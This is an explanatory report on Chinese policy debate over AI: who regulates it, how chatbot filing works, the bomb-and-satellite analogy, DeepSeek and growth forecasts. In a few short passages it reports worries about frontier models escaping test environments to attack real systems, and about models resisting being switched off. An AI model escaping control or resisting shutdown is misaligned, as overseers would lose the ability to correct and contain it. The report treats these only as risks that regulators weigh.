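# Chinese official and expert views on the pace of AI development, safety regulation and competitiveness

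## Who speaks on AI in China, and what rules already exist

China and the United States are home to most of the companies that build the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Chinese government promotes AI as an industry and also regulates it, at first mainly as a new channel for public speech and more recently as a possible source of cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of human control. Officials, economists and scientists in China disagree about how fast the country should develop AI and how strictly safety rules should limit its developers. Their authority varies widely, and a foreign headline about what "China" wants may be based on one newspaper editorial or one delegate's proposal.

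A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Chinese ministries recently proposed numerical thresholds for the term in draft export rules, which Colville summarises in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. A model would count as frontier if it had at least two trillion parameters (the numerical values a model acquires in training), took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, or ranked in the top ten of a leaderboard. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers release many of their best models this way, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models private.

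Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run models. US export controls limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to *Full Stack* (2025), a study by the American research institute RAND, the resulting shortage forces Chinese companies to ration compute, so they run fewer and smaller training jobs.

### The Party and the ministries

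The Communist Party holds political power over AI. Its commissions direct the ministries, and its committees sit inside them. The most authoritative statements come from Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and from the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders he heads. The Politburo holds regular study sessions, at which an expert lectures and Xi then sets out a policy line. At the April 2025 session, which was on AI, Xi called for "self-reliance" and for AI hardware and software that China could control on its own. Officials repeat such phrases in their own documents for years. The phrases set a general direction but rarely contain specific requirements for companies.

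The State Council, China's cabinet, turns policy direction into national programmes that ministries and provinces must carry out. It also has an in-house think tank, the Development Research Center, whose economists brief leaders and publish under their own names. Their articles are advice from inside the system, which the State Council is free to ignore.

Ministries and commissions write nearly all the detailed rules. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which Matt Sheehan wrote after the US–China summit of May 2026, is the fullest guide to which body does what. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, warns that parts of his account are informed speculation. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which leads the drafting of the binding rules on AI and enforces them. It is also the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff,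 so few steps separate its officials from the top leadership. Agencies under the CAC also write technical standards and published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks without legal force. The CAC decides which chatbots may launch, and on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, one of its senior officials, called for vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems.

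The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and has great influence over public funding. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT revealed a gap with the United States, the leadership asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody announced this role, and outsiders cannot tell how well it works. Even so, the NDRC's statements are a good guide to what the government plans to fund or draft next. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, spoke at a press conference on the new five-year plan. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no comprehensive AI law but would speed up work on one.

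The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI and the related standards. For example, on 2 December 2026 it announced a consultation on a compulsory standard to stop humanoid robots from encouraging emotional dependence, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The science ministry advises the leadership on long-term technology and funds large projects, and the commerce ministry controls exports. Several of these bodies often sign one document. Eight of them issued the opinions on AI in manufacturing that appeared in January 2026, according to *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy texts. Unlike a speech by one minister, a jointly signed document suggests that planners and regulators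 have agreed on the text.

The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities but has not led work on the main AI rules. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Other agencies will take his assessment seriously, but it places no duty on developers.

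### Delegates, newspapers, scientists and companies

Each March the Two Sessions bring together the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body of about 2,000 officials, business people, scientists and public figures. The NPC and its Standing Committee pass laws, which override anything a ministry has written, but a single NPC deputy's suggestion has no such force. CPPCC members cannot vote on laws. They file thousands of proposals a year, which the conference's staff pass to the ministries that cover each subject. The ministry has to reply but may decline. A proposal about AI shows what a well-placed person, sometimes a company founder with products to sell, would like the government to do. It is evidence of policy only if a ministry takes up the idea in a document of its own.

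State newspapers differ in standing too. The Party's Central Committee publishes both People's Daily and Guangming Daily, but Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, describes Guangming Daily as a paper for academics, writers and scientists, not a general political newspaper. When it publishes a professor's signed article, that shows only that the editors consider the opinion permissible, though the article gains some weight if the Party journal Qiushi reprints it. Global Times and China Daily often take a sharper tone than the government. In September 2026, after American AI executives had called for slower development, a Global Times editorial attacked Anthropic's "Cold War playbook", while the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, objected in general terms to fearmongering and vicious competition. CNA's *How China is preparing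 for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes both the editorial and Guo, but only Guo was speaking for the government.

Scientists have room to argue wherever the leadership has not settled its view. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* sensibly treats their words on such open questions as some evidence of what they think, though prominent figures seldom contradict Party guidelines in public and a few may repeat a message on instruction. Three names come up often: Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Zhang Bo, head of Tsinghua University's AI institute. State backing for the Beijing academy and the Shanghai laboratory does not make their heads government spokesmen. Zhang's commercial interest also matters, since he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security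 products. Sheehan cautions foreigners that the Chinese who are easiest to talk to often hold little power.

Expert ideas do reach regulators, but slowly. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" in which think tanks, academics and government advisers work on a problem before regulators write rules for it. He uses deepfakes as an example. Face-swap videos alarmed the public, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), regulators took stopgap measures between 2017 and 2020 while asking policy analysts and technical bodies to study the options. Binding rules came into force only in January 2023.

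Companies have a more direct role in making the rules. The best-known model developers are the technology groups Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance and the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). A founder's speech commits only the firm, but some of these companies helped the authorities write the national standard for generative AI services, which sets tests that their own products have to pass. The drafting organisations included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry, according to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

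### The main instruments

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 is the oldest document that still shapes the debate. The State Council wanted China to reach a world-leading level in AI and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with intermediate targets for 2020 and 2025. According to RAND, the financial goals for 2030 were an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. The State Council also wanted a first set of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025. Ministries have since issued many rules, each for a particular kind of service, but China still has no general AI law.

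Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and, in Chinese, Xie, Ren and Zhou's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) are law-firm surveys of the binding rules. The May 2026 document on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, is less binding. CNA describes it as "rules" that require developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. But the official notice, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), uses the term "implementation guidelines", and much of the text promotes agents, suggesting 19 fields of use.

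| Date | Instrument | Issuer | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | National targets up to 2030 |
| In force 1 March 2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | CAC and others | Providers with influence on public opinion file their algorithms; users can switch off personalisation |
| In force 10 January 2023 | Rules on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media) | CAC and others | Filing extends to services that generate text, voices, images or virtual people |
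| In force 15 August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | CAC and others | Public chatbots and image generators need a security assessment and filing |
| August 2025 | AI Plus | State Council | Programme to spread AI through industry, services and administration; the NDRC coordinates it |
| 20 March 2026 | AI ethics review measures | Several ministries | Organisations whose AI work carries ethical risk set up review committees |
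| 8 May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | CAC, NDRC, MIIT | Standards, safety and wider use of agents |
| In force 15 July 2026 | Interim measures on humanlike interaction services | CAC and four others | AI companions: no virtual partners for minors, reminders after two hours of continuous use |

The government also promotes AI use, aiming for 70% adoption of smart terminals and AI agents by 2027, according to Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026). The measures on humanlike services cap fines at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when users are physically harmed, although other laws can add penalties. The regulator's power to suspend a service or delay its launch matters far more to a large company than these fines.

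China has also begun to restrict exports of its own AI. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would require licences to send frontier model technology abroad and would ban a few kinds of export. The licensing requirement was only a proposal, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that exporters had to register affected transfers from that day. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain.

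### How filing works

Filing is the procedure that a public AI service must complete with the cyberspace regulator. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, gives the most detailed account, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers described a procedure that was poorly formalised and changed from month to month. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), confirms that the procedure still has the same two-part structure. For a new chatbot, the steps are roughly as follows.

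1. The company works out whether the duty applies. It covers services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", and officials read those words broadly enough to take in ordinary chatbots and image generators. The trigger is offering a service to the public. Training a model does not set it off.
2. The company files its algorithm with the central CAC, giving the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. Lawyers regard this part as largely a formality.
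3. The company tests its data and its model. Under the national standard in force since 1 November 2025, it may not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. The model must refuse plainly extreme questions and answer the rest.
4. The company hands over its self-assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its bank of test questions.
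5. The company opens test accounts for the provincial CAC office. Officials, or perhaps outside testers working for them, question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, for as many rounds as it takes.
6. The CAC publishes the names of the services that get through, and each service must then display its model's name and filing number. An application that merely calls on a model already on the list goes through a lighter registration with the local office.

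Scholars disagree about whether this registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, has written that many firms now only register their assessments and need no licence. Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view for chatbots aimed at the public, because the authorities see the model before it launches and can keep it offline.

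It is harder to tell how strict they are, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. It had listed 190 models by August 2024. The count reached 346 services by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By the end of February 2026 it was 796, with another 481 applications on the lighter route, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Many firms clearly get through, but the figures don't show how long they waited, or how many firms gave up or weakened their products to pass.

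### What anquan means

English translations of the filing standard's title can mislead because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" (preventing accidents) and "security" (preventing attack or sabotage). The standard's own English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET translated the same words as "Basic Safety Requirements", reasoning that the text deals mainly with unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse.

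The standard classifies 29 of its 31 kinds of risk as illegal and unhealthy information. CSET noted that an earlier version from 2024 included guidance on answering questions about China's political system and history, alongside familiar concerns such as bias and leaks of personal data. A model can therefore pass a Chinese *anquan* assessment without anyone having checked whether it could help an attacker or resist being switched off. English readers may expect such checks when they see *anquan* translated as "security" or "safety".

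Speakers use the word *anquan* for different concerns. Chen Yixin calls for stronger AI *anquan* because foreign models might attack infrastructure, while Zhou Bowen, who wants *anquan* to advance in step with capability, means research on keeping AI systems reliable and under control. The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* is also ambiguous. It can mean "general-purpose AI", such as an ordinary chatbot, or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a system able to do a very wide range of tasks, so an official who promises to develop it may not be promising to build AGI.

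## The argument that AI is a strategic programme like the bomb and the satellite

Some Chinese scientists and company founders want the state to develop general AI the way it ran "two bombs, one satellite" (*liangdan yixing*), its Cold War programme to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. They want the government to choose the goal centrally and direct money, people and equipment towards it.

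Some people who make this comparison mean that China should put its scattered laboratories and companies to work on one national project. Others mean that general AI would be a source of power comparable to the bomb, leaving a country without it at the mercy of a country that had it. A person can support a national project and still doubt that AI would give a country that kind of power.

### The Cold War programme

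The programme began in the mid-1950s, when China was poor and had only a rudimentary scientific base. Cheung (2025) explains in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* that the leadership compensated by giving major funding to a few projects it considered vital to national security, most of them meant to deter an attack. From 1962 a Central Special Commission supervised all of these projects for the top Party leaders. The leadership could also order institutes, factories and workers across the country to help. The bureaucracy was fragmented, but such orders were easy to justify while China felt under threat of war.

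China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, and it launched its first satellite in 1970. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its advisers in 1960, so Chinese weapons scientists had to solve many problems on their own. Cheung credits them with original innovation at a time when most other Chinese researchers were copying foreign machines. He adds that this innovation seems to have been confined to the laboratory, because China produced few of the weapons they designed.

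Science outside the programme fared much worse. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, recalls that Mao's political campaigns cost tens of millions of lives, that the authorities repeatedly persecuted scientists, and that schools and universities closed between 1966 and 1976. The weapons scientists succeeded, but they held a privileged position in a system that was failing nearly everyone else. After Deng Xiaoping turned to economic growth in the late 1970s, the government drastically cut funding for strategic technology.

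Officials commemorate both the success and the hardship of the bomb and satellite programme. People's Daily's *"两弹一星"记* (2026), a June feature in the "Great Journey" series of the Party's main newspaper, describes Plant 221, the former weapons base in Qinghai province where scientists developed both bombs and where students now tour a museum. Official writers also draw a general lesson about the political system. Xi told leading scientists in 2016 that China's greatest advantage was its ability to "concentrate our efforts on doing big things". Huanqiu's *中国加快航天强国建设阔步踏上新征途* (2026), an article for the space programme's seventieth anniversary, applies the lesson to an emergency in November 2025, when astronauts found a crack in a window of their spacecraft and engineers cut a 30-day launch preparation to 16 days. A delegate who cites the bomb and the satellite is therefore appealing to a precedent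 that few officials would want to criticise.

### Zhu Songchun's proposal

In March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zhu Songchun proposed that China treat AI as a strategic programme like the bomb and the satellite. Zhu is a computer scientist at Peking University and directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He made the proposal as a member of the CPPCC, an advisory body, so the ministries were free to decline it. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'* gives an English version of the Chinese press report.

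Zhu called general AI the strategic high ground of technological competition for the next ten to twenty years and compared its influence to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology. He wanted the government to give it the status of a present-day "two bombs, one satellite". He said many Chinese experts had thought general AI unreachable six months earlier, but ChatGPT had made it look close. He expected it to disrupt industry, social governance, the military and "cognitive confrontation", the contest to influence how people think. He said the first country to build a truly general system would hold the "ace in the hole".

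He supported the proposal with figures on American spending. Microsoft had invested more than $3 billion in OpenAI by 2022 and would add $10 billion over the next few years. The United States had also put more than $2 billion into university laboratories working on general AI, a figure he attributed only to a credible public document. These figures are weak support for a state programme, because most of the money came from a private company that expected to profit from OpenAI's products and the rest went to universities. At most they suggest that China needed much more investment, from whatever source.

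Zhu asked the central government to plan domestically controlled groups of research teams, companies and investment funds that would together cover the whole chain from research to industry. He warned that the gap with the United States might otherwise keep widening. His own institute would be an obvious candidate for the funding, which is a reason to be careful with his estimate of how much China needs.

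Other delegates at the same session did not agree on a single state project, even in the excitement after ChatGPT. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, wanted a large technology company to work with a leading research institute, as Microsoft had with OpenAI, and also asked for national open-source projects. Kou Gang, a CPPCC member who teaches at a university's big-data research institute, complained that a few institutions were imitating one another and wasting resources. He recommended emergency state research projects, but he also wanted new market-driven companies to break up the industry's monopolies.

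### How the idea spread

A year later, most delegates had lost interest in racing to general AI. Yu's *Two Sessions on AI* surveyed the March 2024 proposals and found that they regarded it as a distant goal with little bearing on China's economy. They preferred to discuss factories and the AI Plus programme.

Liu Qingfeng, an NPC deputy and chairman of iFlytek, a partly state-owned company known for speech recognition, disagreed. He called general AI a "must-win" in the rivalry with the United States and said the two countries were competing mainly on the general ability of their best models. He estimated that iFlytek's own model would match OpenAI's GPT-4 within six months. He said GPT-5 might then widen the gap to more than a year, but China could close it in one to two years if it organised its computing power, data and training well. He asked the state to fund basic research on algorithms,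 computing infrastructure, domestic open-source platforms and special projects on the ethics of general AI. iFlytek competes in this market and could expect to benefit.

Zhang Yunquan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the clearest appeal that year to the Cold War precedent. He said Chinese companies were wasting scarce computing power by training many similar models, often on top of foreign open ones. He wanted the state to form teams for supercomputing and AI chips like those of the "two bombs, one satellite" programme. He also warned that a country that fell behind in AI could face sanctions and pressure from others.

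People who saw AI as a strategic contest could also be concerned about its risks. Zhou Hongyi told the 2024 session that general models were a contest of national destiny, and in the same proposal called for early precautions and for safety functions inside the models. He also recommended that the government work with companies that had expertise in AI security, which would include his own.

The official term for mobilisation is the new whole-of-nation system, the Xi-era policy of concentrating state and market resources on chosen technologies. The Party's Central Committee adopted the term for key technologies in October 2019. In September 2022 a Party commission chaired by Xi approved a fuller definition, in which the government would target national needs and bottlenecks while the market kept its "decisive role" in allocating resources. Cheung says the new system differs in two ways from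 the one that built the bomb. Planners then usually gave a project to a single research institute, whereas teams from several industries now compete to take part. The managers of the Chang'e 4 Moon mission, for example, accepted bids from outside the space industry. The government also now wants the market to supply more of the money.

Since 2023 a Party commission for science and technology has overseen national research, and the science ministry runs the whole-of-nation policy. Central state-owned companies lead about two dozen research consortia with universities and private firms. Cheung's examples of their fields include industrial software, new energy, advanced materials and computing networks, but not frontier models. Huanqiu's *中科院原院长白春礼:2030年我国人工智能核心产业规模将超过1万亿元* (2023) reports that Bai Chunli, by then a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted to use the whole-of-nation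 system for AI's core technologies. He was speaking in May 2023 at a conference organised by the internet company Sohu.

### What Xi endorsed in April 2025

The Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, its second after one in 2018, is better evidence of the leadership's view because Xi himself set out the policy. He called for concentrated effort on high-end chips and foundational software. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the session, the researcher Kristy Loke concludes that Xi remained committed to the new whole-of-nation system and that the success of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek a few months earlier had not changed his strategy.

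Loke does not think this amounted to a race for general AI. In her reading, Beijing believes it can compete with the United States by putting AI to use, so it has worked on markets, data and access to compute rather than placing its main resources behind a few chosen champions. Helen Toner of CSET notes that the official account of the session mentioned neither large language models nor AGI. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition, older fields than the one that produced ChatGPT.

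Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, reads the same session differently. He thinks the leaders probably see falling behind in AI as an existential threat and that they have joined a contest for supremacy. The text supports Loke more, because Xi named chips and software as targets but not general AI. But the leaders may discuss in private what they leave out of a public summary. Toner allows for this, though she thinks the newer developments may not be central to the leaders' own thinking either.

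Xi also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, say that the Chinese leadership had not used such strong language about AI risk before. Xi asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as well as faster work on laws and ethical guidelines. He did not specify the risks, but his call for both mobilisation and controls in the same speech is hard to reconcile with the idea that a strategic programme needs light regulation.

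The strongest official commitment since then came in March 2026, when the legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the government promised "extraordinary measures" to support AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. This promise uses the language of mobilisation and carries far more authority than any delegate's proposal, but it covers several technologies and does not single out general AI as the equivalent of the bomb.

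Chinese supporters of mobilisation can also cite an American example. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal project to build a national AI platform for scientific research from government data. *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026), by a Fudan University research centre, describes the project as a national mobilisation. Genesis aims to speed up research in many fields, so it is closer to China's new whole-of-nation system than to a race for general AI.

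### What military writers add

On 29 July 2026 PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, interviewed Zhang Shuangxi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, who spoke as an expert and not for the high command. In the interview, *走好中国特色人工智能创新发展之路* (2026), he describes an older generation of scientists who worked under a complete technological blockade, deriving formulas on paper and calculating on abacuses. Accounts of the bomb programme often use the same images, but Zhang uses them to explain the origins of Chinese computing. He draws a lesson of perseverance and independent innovation, by which he too means mobilisation.

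On the military side, Zhu says that the US defence department budgeted more than $13 billion for unmanned systems for fiscal 2026, much of it for humanoid combat robots, swarms on land, at sea and in the air, and systems for extreme environments. He adds that Russia has been making its intelligent equipment more resistant to jamming. This evidence gives an army good reason to take AI seriously, but it lends little support to Zhu's comparison with the atomic bomb, because drones and combat robots do not need general AI and no single one of them would decide a war.

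Strategists also fear that AI could make nuclear retaliation less credible, for instance by helping an attacker find hidden missiles. This would seriously change the military balance by making existing nuclear forces more vulnerable, but it is no reason to think that possessing a general AI system would deter an attack as possessing a warhead does.

### Testing the comparison

The full argument for a strategic programme assumes that China knows what it wants to build, that the state is the main customer and can therefore decide what to fund, that the work can stay secret, and that whoever finishes first gains an advantage others cannot undo. If all four assumptions held, concentrating the country's resources would be an obvious choice, and rules that delayed developers would seriously harm China's strategic position.

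*跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su and Jia 2025) is the fullest published Chinese criticism of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai are associate professors of public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They write mainly about people who want to regulate AI as the world regulates nuclear technology, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger. They also mention the opposite camp, which treats AI as a weapon in great-power rivalry and concludes that accepting any control would mean losing the contest.

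The bomb's designers had a known goal, but developers of general AI do not. The United States had shown in 1945 that a bomb would work, and Chinese scientists could test whether theirs did. Su and Jia point out that researchers do not fully understand how neural networks learn, that they adjust models largely by experience, and that several technical routes compete. Even Chinese advocates of general AI define the goal differently, and a ministry would fund very different laboratories depending on which definition it followed. Liu Qingfeng measured progress against OpenAI's latest model. Zhu told reporters in March 2024 that a general system must be able to do an unlimited number of tasks, find its own tasks and act on its own values, according to Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024). He presented a prototype named Tongtong, which he said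 had the mental and value system of a child of three or four.

Zhu later criticised the rush towards a single method. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, interviewed him for a state-run news service in January 2025, days before DeepSeek released its best-known model. Zhu said that during China's "Battle of the Hundred Models" in 2023, investors had driven companies into the same fashionable field, where they launched imitations and wasted resources without real breakthroughs. He rejected the belief that general AI required only big data, big compute and large models. He said American companies gained from persuading other countries that chips and data were insurmountable barriers. He argued that China should develop its own methods, by which he meant systems that learn to do large tasks from small amounts of data.

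This criticism is compatible with his 2023 proposal, since he still wanted strong teams working under a new form of organisation. But it weakens the comparison with the bomb. If nobody knows which route leads to general AI, planners need to support several, and concentrating money on one may be a mistake. The comparison fits advanced chips much better. Chinese engineers know what a leading chip can do and that foreign factories already make it, so they can measure their progress, much as the bomb's designers could. Xi's choice of targets in April 2025 is consistent with this reasoning.

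AI also has many more customers than the bomb had. The state was the only buyer of nuclear weapons and needed few of them, so the programme could succeed with low output. AI has value largely because businesses, hospitals, schools and public offices use it. Su and Jia argue that AI's uses cannot be fixed in advance and that it has to spread widely before it delivers its benefits. They say it is more like solar power than nuclear power in this respect. Cheung's finding that the old programme seldom got past the laboratory therefore matters more for AI than it did for the bomb. A government that copied that programme too closely might build an impressive model that few people use.

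AI is also less suited to secrecy than the bomb was. Plant 221 could hide its designs, whereas Chinese AI developers have learned a great deal from work that others published. *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a Wall Street Journal investigation of November 2025 republished by Hindustan Times, reports that in early 2024 many Chinese companies still depended on Llama, the open-weight models from the American company Meta. DeepSeek then released open-weight models of its own. Su and Jia fear that calling AI a nuclear-scale technology would push research into secret projects with few participants and so slow innovation. Beijing has since moved some way towards secrecy with its draft export rules of October 2026, although these exempt open-source technology that is already public.

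China's own history is evidence against the assumption that the first country to build a strategic technology wins. China got the bomb nineteen years after the United States, and later than the Soviet Union, Britain and France, but it still obtained the deterrent it wanted. The precedent supports building an important capability even when a country is late, which is a weaker conclusion than Zhu's claim that China should be first.

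Zhu's conclusion depends on the assumption that the first general AI would stop others from catching up. The most plausible way this could happen is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. The Wall Street Journal's reporters write that an AI that surpassed people and could improve itself might give its owner unshakable scientific, economic and military superiority. If a small lead can grow in this way, a country that starts late may never recover, and the case for urgency is strong. Someone who doubts that a lead would grow this way has much less reason to treat AI like the bomb.

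*A Reshaped World?*, written by scholars at Huaqiao University after ChatGPT's release, also argues that leadership in AI will affect the distribution of global power, through influence over standards, faster productivity growth and control of information. A leading country could gain a lot from all of these, but only gradually, as people used its products. Su and Jia cite electricity, which took about fifty years to raise productivity after the technology first appeared. The Journal's reporters find the American–Soviet contest over computers a better analogy for AI than the space race. The United States won the computer contest over decades, and the innovations spread through its armed forces, universities and companies.

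Su and Jia also worry that comparing AI to nuclear technology misleads people. Both stand out from the other technologies of their day, they write, and observers mistake this shared status for a deeper likeness. Governments may then spend so much on AI that they miss the next important technology, just as many experts before 2022 doubted that AI would be transformative. Talk of nuclear-style treaties may even encourage countries to race, because they remember that nuclear treaties restricted latecomers and may hurry to develop AI before any rules exist. Su and Jia accuse American hawks of choosing Cold War comparisons to win support for policies they already favoured. The same suspicion can fairly apply to Chinese delegates who cite the bomb while asking for funds in their own field.

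Their paper weakens the claim about power more than the claim about mobilisation. A country can still organise a national effort around a technology that spreads easily and has many civilian uses, and the new whole-of-nation system is meant to do this. They also understate how much AI depends on scarce equipment. They call its technical barriers relatively low, yet Chinese companies have to ration their training because they don't have enough chips. Chip factories, unlike algorithms, are expensive and easy to locate, so in this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons than they allow.

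### DeepSeek and the state-led model

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and financed it largely through his own hedge fund. In early 2025 its model R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best product at a fraction of the cost. The government had been pressing for such a result for months. According to Hindustan Times, one leading AI company received calls from ten government agencies in one month of 2024, and more than a dozen local governments offered researchers subsidised computing power. Officials also built public data sets and helped start-ups raise money. But DeepSeek had received relatively little of this help.

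This is strong evidence that China did not need a central programme to build a competitive model. It also casts doubt on Zhu and Zhang Yunquan's complaint that China was wasting resources because many companies were training similar models. DeepSeek was one of those companies, and planners who had picked a few champions in 2023 might well have passed over a start-up owned by a hedge fund. Some duplication may be necessary to find an unexpected winner. DeepSeek does support Zhu on one point, since its engineers made up for limited compute with better algorithms.

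Defenders of the state-led approach count DeepSeek among its successes. Pan Jiaofeng, a state-funded researcher on science planning, lists it among the achievements of Chinese science since Xi took power and praises it for avoiding the usual strategy of amassing computing power. He credits concentrated national effort with advances in chips and aircraft engines. A defender could also argue that the new whole-of-nation system has always given companies a large role, and that the state's job is to provide what a hedge fund cannot. The government is now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the power grid and plans to link hundreds of data centres into a shared pool of computing power by 2028.

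This division of labour is reasonable, but much of the original comparison no longer holds. The state chose, funded and used the bomb, but it did not choose DeepSeek or provide most of its funding. If every private success counts as a success for the whole-of-nation system, it is also hard to say what would count as a failure. Xi met Liang and other technology executives in February 2025, and Premier Li Qiang reportedly told officials that China "finally" had a model to be proud of, but this support came after DeepSeek had already proved itself.

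Chips are a fairer test, because the state has led their development for years and private money alone is unlikely to be enough. The results are mixed. In 2018 the science ministry's newspaper listed 35 technologies that other countries could deny to China, and by 2023 Chinese media counted only 14 still on the list. Pan cites a forecast that China would have 28% of the world's capacity to make mature chips by 2025, but the most advanced AI models depend on more sophisticated chips. In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Engineering placed integrated circuits among the five industrial sectors where China was furthest behind. Cheung reports that an updated assessment in 2023 still expected all five to trail the world's leaders in 2030.

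## The economic case for speed, and its Chinese critics

Economists who want China to develop AI quickly usually want to keep the economy growing now that its old sources of growth have weakened. Investment in property and infrastructure drove Chinese growth for decades, but both are sputtering, according to a September 2026 article in the IMF's magazine (IMF 2026). The article finds more strength in what China's statistics bureau calls the "three new" economies: new industries, business formats and business models. Their combined value added grew by about 10% a year between 2016 and 2024.

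Officials hope for growth from "new quality productive forces", a Xi-era term for industries that raise output through technology instead of more construction and cheap labour. Huang Yiping, dean of Peking University's National School of Development and a member of the central bank's monetary policy committee, expects growth up to 2035 to depend on these forces and on domestic demand. In Peking University's *Economist Huang Yiping on why China’s AI push must be ‘job-oriented’* (2025), a December interview, he proposes measuring progress by total factor productivity, the ratio of an economy's output to its inputs, which rises when a country gets more from its workers and machines, not when it just adds more of them.

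About 300 million Chinese people will retire over the next decade, threatening pension budgets, according to *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*, a March 2026 Gulf Times report. The government had just set a 2026 growth target of 4.5% to 5%, its lowest since the 1990s. If AI lets each remaining worker produce more, the economy can support more retirees without shrinking. Ji Mo, chief China economist at DBS Bank, said in May 2025 that AI's contribution could "partially offset" problems such as ageing. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes her, then turns to the many Chinese experts who doubt such claims. His survey, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, is the fullest English collection of their views.

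### How much growth economists expect

Justin Yifu Lin is among the most optimistic. He was chief economist of the World Bank from 2008 to 2012, heads the Institute of New Structural Economics at Peking University and sits on the CPPCC's Standing Committee. In March 2026 he called AI Plus a vital tool for raising productivity and letting Chinese industries leapfrog their rivals, according to China Daily's *Justin Yifu Lin* (2026). His example was the car industry, where China was a follower in combustion-engine cars but became a leader in electric vehicles and autonomous driving. A new technology can help latecomers this way because it makes established firms' experience less valuable. In Peking University's *China holds clear advantages in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2026), Lin says China now stands on the same starting line as developed countries.

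Lin told the Boao Forum, a conference for political and business leaders, on 24 March 2026 that China could grow by around 8% a year through 2035. He cited AI, nuclear fusion and quantum computing, as well as nearly six million graduates a year, according to Xin (2026) in *China has potential to grow at around 8% a year through 2035*. He forecasts that China can sustain 5% to 6% in practice, according to Nurmamat in *China can sustain 5 to 6% GDP growth through 2035*. Even this lower range exceeds the government's target. Neither figure shows how much AI would add, because Lin's reasons also include other technologies, talent and the size of the market.

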